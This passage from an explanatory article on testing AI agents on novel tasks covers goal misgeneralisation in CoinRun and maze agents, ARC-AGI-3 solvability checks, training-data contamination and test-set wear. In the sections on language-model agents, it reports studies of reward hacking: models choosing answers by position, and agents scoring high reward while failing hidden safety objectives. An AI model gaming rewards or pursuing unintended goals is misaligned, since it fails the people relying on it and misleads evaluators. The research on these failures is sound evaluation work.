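| Starting model | WebShop, after training on Sokoban | Sokoban, after training on WebShop |
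|---|---|---|
| 20 steps on WebShop | 34.4 → 15.0 | 12.5 → 12.8 |
| warmed up on recorded runs | 38.3 → 34.0 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

With the earlier model, training on Sokoban ruined performance on WebShop, but training on WebShop did not harm performance on Sokoban. With the warmed-up model, performance fell more on Sokoban. The recorded runs used for the warm-up included WebShop but not Sokoban, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the warm-up consolidated the abilities it covered and left others easier to lose. A model's original training could have a similar effect, but testers usually know much less about what it covered.

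Transfer also depends on how the agent is trained. An agent trained on WebShop scored 17.0 in ALFWorld, below the starting model's 21.9, but one trained with the irrelevant advertisements scored 25.8, so transfer between the same two environments went from harmful to helpful. Reasoning step by step had an even larger effect. The agent trained on ALFWorld scored 30.5 in WebShop when it reasoned before acting, and 1.0 when it trained and acted without reasoning. Some of that difference may be because the starting model was already worse at shopping without reasoning. In the warehouse study, larger networks trained on the same recordings did better on the held-out tasks, up to about 6 million parameters.

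A distance calculated from the rules of two tasks can describe the tasks correctly, but it contains no information about the agent. A claim about transfer also has to specify the agent, including its starting model, what it observes and how it trained.

### Reporting several distances

Visús and colleagues doubt that one measure can suit every problem and every method of transfer, and recommend using several. A practical set for a tester would be one distance based on the rules or goals, one based on what the agent observes, and the losses of a few reference agents with different starting models. The tester should calculate all of these before testing the new agent and report each one separately for each test task.

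Take the developer who trains an office agent on two calendars and a spreadsheet. Three held-out applications might give results like these, which are invented for illustration:

| Held-out application | Difference in text | Difference in rules | Loss for reference agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of the training calendars, in Portuguese | large | none | small |
| a new calendar that emails every guest on saving | small | one | large |
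| an invoicing system | large | many | large |

The invoicing system is far from training by all three measures. The Portuguese calendar is probably easier than it looks, judging by its rules and the reference agents' small loss, provided the new agent's language model knows Portuguese as well as theirs did. If it doesn't, their small loss can't be used to predict the new agent's. The new calendar seems close to training by both its text and the number of changed rules. Only the reference agents' losses indicate a larger difference, which arises because saving drafts along the way was harmless in training but now sends each draft to the guests.

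With enough test tasks, the developer can also check whether a distance that takes little compute ranks the tasks in the same order as the reference agents' losses do. If it does, it can help choose further tasks of the same kind for similar agents. The developer should repeat the check after changing the starting model, because that change alone reversed the result for WebShop and Sokoban.

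## Checking that a novel task has a correct answer the agent can find

If every reference agent does badly on a held-out task, the task may be very different from the training tasks, or it may be faulty. Suppose the new calendar has a button for saving a meeting as a draft, but the agent's screenshot cuts the button off. No agent can then prepare the meeting without emailing the guests. Or suppose the instruction is to book "the usual room", but nothing in the calendar or the training tasks shows which room that is. The agent can book a room, but it can't tell which one is right.

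Each example fails a different condition. A task is *solvable* if some sequence of actions open to the agent achieves the intended result, which isn't true of the calendar task with the missing button. A task is *determinate* if the agent's training, its instructions and what it can observe during the test settle what the intended result is, and they don't settle it in the task that refers to "the usual room". Scores alone don't distinguish either problem from a failure to generalise.

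One successful run is enough to show that a task is solvable. Designers are more likely to overlook whether the agent has enough information to determine the correct answer, because they already know which answer they intend.

### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran experiments to look for agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue a goal other than the intended one. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

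Their first test used CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores coins will still collect some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline implies, so they didn't ignore it completely.

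The agents could also have been heading for the end wall rather than just running to the right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. However, the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them, so a tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have got it wrong.

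Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and a larger share reduced it further. A related maze experiment suggests that small variations in the goal's position help less. When the goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner during training, agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents did better as the region grew, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

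### Colour against shape

In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't rely on location to find it. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

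Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". The condition matters because whether the agent succeeds depends on what its designer wanted. Two designers could train agents in mazes where the only goal is a yellow line, using the same reward and random seed, although one wants an agent that collects yellow things and the other wants one that collects diagonal lines. Their agents would be identical, but in the test the first designer would report 89% success and the second 11%.

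The same holds whenever two reward functions agree in every situation that the agent meets in training. No learning method can work out from those rewards alone which function the designer meant. An agent that picks the gem with probability *q* scores *q* under one intention and 1 − *q* under the other, so its average over the two is one half, whatever *q* is. The test measures which feature the agent follows, but it can't show that either choice is a mistake. The measurement is still useful, because a designer who finds that agents tend to follow colour can vary the goal's colour in training.

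The agent's preference for the gem could be partly due to the gem being easier to see. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment with over 1,000 agents and found that shrinking the image from 512 to 64 pixels a side made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent that heads for whichever object it can see, and chooses at random if it sees both or neither, would pick the gem in 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 65% of mazes without preferring either. Visibility therefore can't explain all of the 89%, and the first agent they trained after redrawing the objects to remove the difference still preferred the gem.

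They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent played 1,000 test levels. An agent on its way to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of levels counted as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents preferred it and others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent.

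The likely reason is that a screen makes yellow from red and green light. An agent that learned to detect the yellow line through the red channel has trouble seeing a green line and goes for the gem. Agents that use the green channel can see both objects, and they seem to be the ones that chose the line. This doesn't explain everything, since in a simpler version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and a red line.

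The tester describes the difference between the objects in terms of colour and shape, but the network may be using some other feature. An agent's preference can also vary between training runs. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A tester should repeat the training with several seeds before attributing a preference to the training method.

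### When a wrong choice is an error

One reply is that designers do know the goal, and nobody set out to train an agent that runs to the right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the goal in CoinRun as correctly specified, because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same experiment to illustrate how a model can draw incorrect general lessons from its training data. Users also suffer the consequences of such a mistake, whether the agent or its ambiguous training is to blame. For example, if the dishwasher firm trains its robot in flats where the dirty dishes always stand to the left of the sink, the robot might wash a customer's clean plates because they are on the left.

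This reply is right about whether an agent is fit for use. The firm knows that it wants dirty dishes washed, so it should test for that and not sell a robot that fails. But even if a reward function would be correct on every possible level, the agent's only evidence was the rewards it saw on levels where the coin was at the end. Google DeepMind (2022) points out that two models can behave identically in training and have different goals, even if the reward favours only intended behaviour.

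The same result can therefore support the claim that this robot will fail in some kitchens, but not that its learning method generalises badly. To support the second claim, the tester has to show that the agent had evidence of the intended goal and didn't use it.

One experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to showing this. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only when it opened a chest, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It had never received a reward for picking up a key, so its training contained evidence that keys were only a means to open chests. This makes it easier to defend calling the behaviour an error than in the yellow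 gem experiment, though keys were so scarce in training that collecting every one had always made sense.

What an agent can infer also depends on its prior knowledge. People who have played platform games expect to collect coins. A language model trained on text about games very probably encodes the same expectation, while a network that starts from random weights does not. The same task can therefore have a correct answer that the language model can infer but the randomly initialized network cannot.

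### Stated goals in language-model agents

A tester can tell a language model what to do, which should remove much of the ambiguity, but recent experiments show that training can still lead the model to follow something else. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question is option A, and the model learns to choose answers by their position. The paper presents this as a language-model version of CoinRun. Unlike in CoinRun, however, the question itself asks for the correct option, so a model that picks A when A is wrong has made a mistake by a standard it was given. The designer still caused the problem by never shuffling the options.

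*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent in grid worlds, with the goal stated in the prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. But in a version where a key had no function, it still influenced the agent's behaviour. The paper tentatively attributes this to the model associating keys with progress in games. Because the prompt specified the goal, a tester can fairly count any detour to the useless key as an error.

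It is less clear whether a test is fair when it scores agents on an objective they weren't told about. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests models in text versions of grid worlds that have an observed reward and a hidden safety objective. Frontier models earned high reward but did poorly on the hidden objective. The comparison is fair if any sensible assistant would infer the objective, such as not breaking the furniture. If the objective is more arbitrary, a low score may show only that the agent had no way to know what the designer wanted. High scores can also mislead, since some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

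Reinforcement learning should favour the policies that earn the most reward on the training tasks, but policies that tie for the most reward there may behave very differently elsewhere (*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, 2026).

Researchers can study an agent's behaviour on a novel task without deciding which behaviour is correct by trying to predict what the agent will do. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in over 100 different ways, tests each in more than 250 out-of-distribution environments, and tries to predict their behaviour from how they were trained. For example, a prediction that an agent will take a yellow gem can be checked without knowing whether its designer wanted it to.

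Changing the training data can also break an unwanted association in language models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces a model's tendency to write "i hope it is correct" after two-part mathematics questions to its fine-tuning examples. Adding examples of the same kind without the phrase changed how often the model used it. The model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how many such examples reinforcement learning would need.

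### How ARC-AGI-3's designers check that games can be solved

The goals in ARC-AGI-3 are hidden but still well defined, because an agent can discover them by playing. The designers then have to show that someone can do this.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes trials in which ten members of the public attempted each game once, without instructions. A game qualified only if at least two of them independently completed every level. The trials covered 414 candidate games and 486 people. Staff prompted players to finish after 20 minutes on a game, and play ended at 30 minutes. When a game failed, its developer looked at the level where players dropped out, watched recordings to see why, and revised the game. This review helps to distinguish an unclear rule from a puzzle that is merely difficult.

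If two of ten testers solve a game, that proves a person can find a solution, but not that most people can. If only one person in ten could solve a game, two or more of ten testers would still solve it about 26% of the time, and a game that fails can be revised and tested again. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players solved the public game r11l, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. Across all 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended in a complete solution, and the designers intend the private games to be harder.

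The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game. A forum user, momom2, objects that this rule guarantees high human scores and calls it "basically p-hacking". The objection partly applies to a headline that compares 100% for humans with less than 1% for machines, because the typical person doesn't solve every game. But the trials still work as a check on solvability, because two solvers are plenty to show that a game can be solved.

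The designers also check that players are unlikely to win by luck. They first run programs that press buttons at random for up to a million steps, and these programs must not win any level after the first. Another program maps each level by trying the available actions and merging routes that lead to the same state. The designers use this map to calculate or bound the chance that random play will win, and they accept a level only if that chance is at most 1 in 10,000. First levels appear to be exempt, because they serve as tutorials. In the game ls20, random play has a chance of exactly 1 in 355 of winning the first level, about 28 times the limit.

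A task that passes this check may still be solvable by a more efficient search that involves little understanding. In a 2025 competition on preview games, the winning program learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. A designer should therefore also run a program that searches efficiently but does not model the game's rules.

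### What human solutions prove about fairness to a machine

A human solution shows that the rules are consistent, the game can be won, and it contains enough clues for a player with human eyesight, memory and experience, any of which an agent may lack. In half the cases, the line in the maze vanished from the agent's smaller image, though a person looking at the full-sized maze would have seen it. The designer can catch such problems by looking at exactly what the agent receives.

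A larger dispute about ARC-AGI-3 concerned memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official test program discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could still see recent moves and its brief notes on them, but unlike human testers, it had to play without remembering the plan behind each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

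OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect on private games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting scored 62.7% with a standard program that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 98.6% with a program that preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize defends the standard program on the grounds that it treats all companies' models alike and that a generally intelligent system should manage with it. It is reasonable to test whether a model can do so, but a low score with that program can't show that the model is unable to work out the games. ARC Prize now reports both results.

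The 98.6% result also confirms that a machine can find nearly all the answers from the clues in the games, which the human trials could only suggest.

Prior experience is harder to equalise. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they solved the public games. In 37 of 144 successful runs (25.7%), the player compared something in the game to knowledge from outside it. One player, for example, at first mistook an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games. Players also correctly anticipated 4.0% of the rules before those rules had taken effect. Successful language-model agents made outside comparisons about as often (21.8%) and anticipated rules more often. Human trials are therefore a better guide to whether a game is fair to a language model than to whether it is fair to a small network trained from scratch, which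 has no such outside knowledge.

The human baseline used to score each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so anyone who got stuck is left out. On the last level of bp35, only two of the 14 players count. An agent that needs 1.5 times the baseline number of actions scores (1 ÷ 1.5)² ≈ 44% for the level. OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 48% is therefore about average for a person, though it looks like half of human ability.

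ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline. It switched to the median, which is less sensitive to one lucky player, partly because a top score on at least one level depended on luck. The level was solvable, but an early choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach, and players had no way to know which choice was better.

### Checks and remedies

A designer can go through the following checks before using a new task:

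| Check | How to carry it out | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone solve it? | find one complete solution by a person, a planning program or a specialist | repair the task or drop it |
| Can a player win without understanding it? | run random play and a simple search | make the win depend on more steps, or drop the task |
| Does the agent receive the clues that the solver used? | inspect the agent's own images, text and memory | restore the missing information, or drop the task |
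| Do the training and instructions fit only one goal? | list other goals that would have earned the same reward in training | add an instruction, or vary the feature in training |
| If the goal or a rule is hidden, can the agent discover it? | check that its actions produce evidence and that it can remember them | allow exploration over several attempts |

Even with a sound task, an agent could score low because it pursued another goal or because it couldn't play. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes the two by also scoring agents on levels where the intended and unintended goals require the same behaviour, and by measuring how well they achieve the unintended goal on levels where the goals differ. In its version of the keys and chests game, the levels where the goals differ have at most three chests within reach, so an agent that carries more than three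 keys can evidently collect keys but is collecting too many.

Every remedy changes what the test measures. Adding an instruction makes the score depend partly on how well the agent follows instructions, and letting the agent explore makes it depend partly on how fast the agent learns. If 2% of CoinRun's training levels have the coin in a random place, random coin positions in the test are no longer out of distribution.

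Some remedies also won't work for certain agents. The maze agents can't read instructions, and their networks have no memory, so they can't learn from earlier attempts. A designer who wants them to collect lines could instead make that goal clear in training, by using lines and gems in yellow, blue and green and rewarding only the lines. The test would then offer a purple line and a yellow gem. The purple line would still be new, but training would have given the agents evidence that shape matters and colour doesn't, so going for the gem would be a mistake.

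## Showing that the agent has not already met the test tasks

The designers of the maze agents generated every maze used in training, so they can know that the purple line would be new to the agents. A language model's training data may include text about mazes, coloured lines and this experiment, and even its developer may not know whether it does. If an agent has already practised the test tasks, a high score is weak evidence of how well it copes with new ones. The tester therefore has to find out what the agent met in training, or choose tasks that it can't have met.

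### One simulator or most of the web

When an agent starts from random weights and learns in a single simulator, the tester can record all of its experience. In CoinRun, a list of the training seeds is enough to recreate every level the agent could have met. A short program can check each test level against the list and reject duplicates, much as DeepMind did with the games in XLand. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check.

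A pretrained language model has no list of what it was trained on, or none that outsiders can see. Its developer trains it first on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, then usually on worked examples, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks that the developer writes, buys or generates. A test task can enter the training data at any of these stages. Somebody may post a solution on a forum, or a user may paste the task into a chat that the developer later trains on. An agent that can search the web may also look up the answer during the test.

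Even a cooperative developer can't easily show that an agent hasn't already met a test task. Suppose the developer lets a tester search a random 1% of its training documents, and five documents in the full collection contain the task. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 4.9%, so the search will probably find nothing. A search of the full collection would find exact copies, but it could miss a translation, a screenshot or a paraphrase.

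Solutions to public tasks also accumulate over time. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that over a million games have been played on the benchmark and that ARC Prize records each AI run together with the model's reasoning. A model later trained on such recordings would already have seen how others played the games.

### Copies, variants and dense coverage

Training data can overlap with a test in several ways, and some are much harder to detect than others. For a DoorKey test level, they might be:

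| What the training data contain | How it helps on the test level | How a tester could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| the same level | the agent can replay the 18 moves | compare the level with the training levels |
| the level's mirror image, or the same level with another key colour | the agent can replay the moves, with left and right swapped if necessary | undo reflections and colour changes, then compare |
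| a million other DoorKey levels | the agent has a well-practised routine for almost any layout | measure the distance to the nearest training levels |

*Contamination* usually means exact copies and close variants. The last row describes dense coverage, which can happen without anyone leaking or copying a test task. Suppose every puzzle of some type combines two of 1,000 basic rules, which makes 499,500 possible pairs. An agent that practises on a million randomly generated puzzles will meet about 86% of the pairs. After three million, it will have met about 99.8%, so even a secret test puzzle will almost certainly use a pair it has practised.

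Dense coverage of the test tasks in training is a problem only for some claims about an agent. A firm that needs invoices processed will want an agent that has practised on a million of them. But the agent's score on one more invoice isn't evidence that it could handle a kind of document it has never practised on.

A test by Agno, a company that sells software for building agents, suggests how much prior exposure can raise a score. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games from a cold start, but 88.78 and 96.42 in two runs where it received notes from GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's own score changed much less, from 96.15 cold to between 94.81 and 100 in three warm runs, though the warm runs took fewer actions (7,189 to 7,891, against 9,422). These are single runs by a vendor, and notes in a prompt aren't the same as training. Still, the results suggest that exposure can greatly raise a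 weak agent's score while barely changing that of an agent near the top of the scale.

### What happened to the first two ARC benchmarks

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are the static predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. Each of their puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The designers made every puzzle different from the others and from anything they found on the web, and they kept the official test puzzles secret.

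*ARC-AGI-3* argues that keeping the test puzzles secret is no longer enough. A developer can ask a model to write new puzzles of the same type, solve them, and check the solutions with a program. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, the model has covered so much of the distribution that a secret puzzle drawn from it requires little or no adaptation. The benchmark's designers believe this has happened with frontier models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

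Gemini 3 Deep Think's training data almost certainly included ARC material. Part of the evidence is its reasoning about grids that it received as plain arrays of digits. It wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which match ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would give a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. The colours also don't match the standard code for text terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

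The trace doesn't show what that material was. Gemini could have learned the colours from the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which date from 2019, and ARC Prize describes the public sets of the first two benchmarks as a training resource. It could also have learned them from papers and code about the benchmark. The trace therefore doesn't show that Gemini had seen a secret puzzle, that Google had generated practice puzzles, or that the exposure had raised Gemini's score.

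Other results show that even small models can do well after heavy practice on this type of puzzle. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 ARC competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a 4-billion-parameter model that was trained on generated puzzles and trained further during the test. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network that learned only from ARC data. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles after just over four hours on one chip, so a network without general training can match much larger models on this benchmark.

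The same small network solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grid. Part of the drop must come from difficulty, since a person takes about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The network's success on ARC-AGI-1 does not show how larger models got their scores, but it means that a score of 76% on that benchmark is no longer good evidence of a broad ability to deal with new problems.

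### Keeping the test tasks private

The most obvious defence is to keep the test tasks secret. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each. ARC Prize uses the *semi-private* set for models that run on a company's own servers. It acknowledges a small risk of leaks because those servers receive the games. It reserves the *fully private* set for its competition and shares it with very few partners.

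Keeping the test tasks private makes them harder to copy directly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults, such as a button missing from a screenshot or an instruction that fits two answers. Readers therefore have to trust the organisation that runs the test. If the private tasks come from the same distribution as the public ones, keeping them private also doesn't prevent dense coverage, where the agent has trained on tasks very similar to those in the test.

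ARC Prize therefore deliberately made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, with little overlap in mechanics. A developer who studies the public games learns the format but little about what the private games require. ARC-AGI-3 also has more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one.

The designers made the private games significantly harder than the public ones, so scores on the two sets are hard to compare. With ARC Prize's official test program, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private games. The model might have benefited from exposure to the public games, but the difference in difficulty alone could explain the gap.

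The same problem affected a popular ranking of language models in October 2026. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index switched to a large share of tasks that were both secret and deliberately ambiguous, and that Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight. These models may have trained on the old public tasks, or they may just be worse at ambiguous ones. There is no way to tell, because the index changed both secrecy and ambiguity at once.

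### Newer tasks and disguised tasks

A tester can also write tasks after the developer has finished collecting training data. OpenAI gives an example from Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge cutoff. The researcher Ethan Mollick showed the model beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. Text from before the cutoff can't describe that challenge, but the game is a sequel, and players had written about the first one for years. A recent release date therefore rules out earlier copies of the task, but the agent may still be familiar with similar tasks.

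The published cutoff may also apply only to the first stage of training. A developer can add newer material later, when it trains the model on worked examples or with reinforcement learning. The tester should therefore ask when the last stage ended, or use tasks written after the model's release.

A published task may not be new to models released after it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (Rodionov, 2026) tested coding agents on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Two set-ups with GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level, and the one that didn't require a simulator or verifier used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. But the model was released after the games, so Rodionov can't rule out that it had already been exposed to them, and claims only that agents have saturated the public set.

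Replacing the tasks regularly would avoid this, but testing new ones on people costs money. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At that rate, ten attempts at each of the 414 candidate games would cost about $53,000 before bonuses, roughly as much as two runs of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set at its highest effort. Coming up with the games may be harder than paying for the trials, since, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, ideas were often the most difficult part of development. The new games also have to be as difficult as the old ones for the scores to be comparable.

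Disguising an existing task takes less work than building a new one. The tester can rename the objects, change the colours, or replace digits with letters so that an agent can't recall an answer it learned for the original version. ARC-AGI-3 takes a similar precaution from the start by giving each game a four-character code, such as ls20. Its designers keep the game's longer working name private because it might give away the goal.

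A disguise may make a task harder, so a lower score on the disguised version doesn't prove that the agent had memorised the original. For example, a model trained on millions of tables of digits may do worse when the same table is written in letters. To allow for this, the tester can apply the same disguise to tasks that the agent can't have met. In an invented example, the disguise lowers the score from 80% to 60% on the old tasks and from 70% to 65% on the new ones. The added difficulty seems to account for about 5 points of the drop on the old tasks, and the other 15 or so may be due to memory. However, if the agent has trained extensively on tasks of the same type, its scores may stay high on both disguised sets, and the test won't detect that training.

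### How a test set wears out

Even a test set that nobody leaks loses value each time a developer uses its scores to make decisions. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of an agent on 55 games, counts each game as won or lost, and keeps the best version. Suppose also that every version would win exactly half of all such games in the long run. Chance alone then spreads the scores with a standard deviation of

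$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{55}} \approx 6.7 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the company can expect its best version to score about 67%. On new games, that version would win only half. By choosing the version with the highest score, the company has learned something about these 55 games without seeing any of them. The real gap is smaller because versions of one agent tend to win the same games, but it grows with every version the company tries.

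Testers can keep a test set useful for longer by limiting how often a developer may submit an agent, by reporting rounded scores, or by reserving one set for a single final test. Each measure gives the developer less information for improving the agent. A workable compromise is to let developers test as often as they like on one set and to use another only for the version they intend to release.

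Each time a model that runs on a company's servers is tested, the test tasks are sent to that company. Official scores exist for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's servers have received the semi-private games in tests of at least four models since March 2026. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on them, but with each new model tested, the claim that the games are secret from OpenAI depends more on the company's conduct.

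### Novelty to the developer

A program can succeed on a task it has never met because its developers have met many like it. The winning program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. It had never met those puzzles, but its developers could study the public ones and choose operations likely to be useful, so the score partly measured how well the developers understood this type of puzzle.

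ARC Prize wants its official scores to show how a system handles a type of task that its developer did not prepare it for. It tries to exclude training on particular games and writing strategies for them. It also tries to exclude preparation for ARC-AGI-3 in general, such as training on thousands of generated lookalikes or giving the model instructions on how to play such games. To show how little a score on the public games can mean, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

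The harness experiment mentioned earlier was meant to show that developers' preparation for some games transfers little to others. The researchers built their harnesses around the public games ls20, ft09 and vc33, without access to the full public set. One of these programs, the Duke harness, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but the score on bp35 stayed at 0.0%. ARC Prize compares this harness to a later competition entry in which the model plays by writing and running Python code in a live session.

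The result for tr87 shows that the model could read the grids and send valid moves but lacked a good way of working. The two scores only weakly support the designers' other conclusion, that a harness's success on games its developers know does not carry over to games they don't. Neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games that the researchers started from, so the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. Only 2 of 14 people solved bp35, so the harness may have failed there because the game is hard. Comparing the average score on many games that the developers knew with the average on equally difficult games that they didn't would give much better evidence.

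Later results make the failure on bp35 look less permanent. Rodionov's agents completed all 25 public games with a newer model, using a control program that contains no strategies for solving games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists Tycho, a system whose developers reported a score of 100.0% on the public games in July 2026. These results don't show how well the systems would do on private games, because the systems' developers could study the public ones.

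Whether the developer's knowledge should count depends on the intended use. If a company's engineers will adapt its office agent to each customer's software, their work is part of what the customer buys, and the test should let them adapt the agent to the test software. If customers will connect the agent to software the company has never heard of, the test software must be new to the company too. In that case, different people should write the held-out invoicing application and the agent's instructions, and the person writing the instructions shouldn't see the application before the test.

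### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026. Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which reproduces a post by ARC Prize, shows that 1.5% was still enough for the lead at the start of June. GPT-6 Astra then far surpassed these scores in September. Some of the official results are:

| Time | Model | Test program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
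| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.50% |
| about 1 June | Opus 4.8 | standard | 1.5% |
| by late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | preserves the model's reasoning | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had played under different conditions. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase between two models from the same company, and the test program can't explain it.

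The results with the standard program give some reason to doubt that leaked games explain Astra's scores. An agent that had memorised the solutions would need little reasoning to repeat them and would gain little from keeping its earlier reasoning. But with this program, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, and it did far better again when it could keep its earlier reasoning. It seems to have worked out much of each game as it played. The results with the other program are less clear, because Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none". That run cost more than any other with the same program, so the model may have reasoned in its visible notes or over a longer stretch of play.

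The number of actions is just as ambiguous. ARC Prize reports that Astra, at maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. People playing a game for the first time need some actions to find out what the keys do. Astra may explore more cleverly than people, or it may already know what games like these usually contain. A tester could compare its moves on the first level of each game with the shortest possible solution. An agent that had memorised the level would go straight to the goal, while one that had only practised similar games would probably still try a few keys.

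Dense practice on similar tasks is harder to rule out than a leak of the test tasks. When ARC Prize tested the first models on ARC-AGI-3 in March, their developers could have known little about the benchmark. By September, the format, the public games, many recordings and several successful harnesses were public, and OpenAI had published an article about its own models' failures. The benchmark therefore can't have been as unfamiliar to Astra's developers as it was to the developers of Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't describe the model's training data, so readers can't tell whether it practised on generated games similar to those in the benchmark. The private games differ from the public ones, which limits how much such practice could help, but all of them share a grid, a small set of actions and a style of design.

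In a statement that OpenAI published with the model, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praises its ability to "navigate and solve novel environments". The scores support this if "novel" means that the model had probably not played those particular games before, but they don't show that this type of game was new to the model or its developers. ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it amounts to human-level general intelligence.

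It will be even harder to claim that the benchmark is new to later models, since they can also train on what people have written about Astra's success, including examples of its notes. To find out whether Astra can handle a type of task that nobody prepared it for, a tester would need tasks written after its training, in a format other than ARC's, by people who had kept them from OpenAI. Changing the format alone might be informative. If Astra can still work out hidden rules and goals in the menus of an invented office program, practice on coloured grids is a much less likely explanation for its scores.

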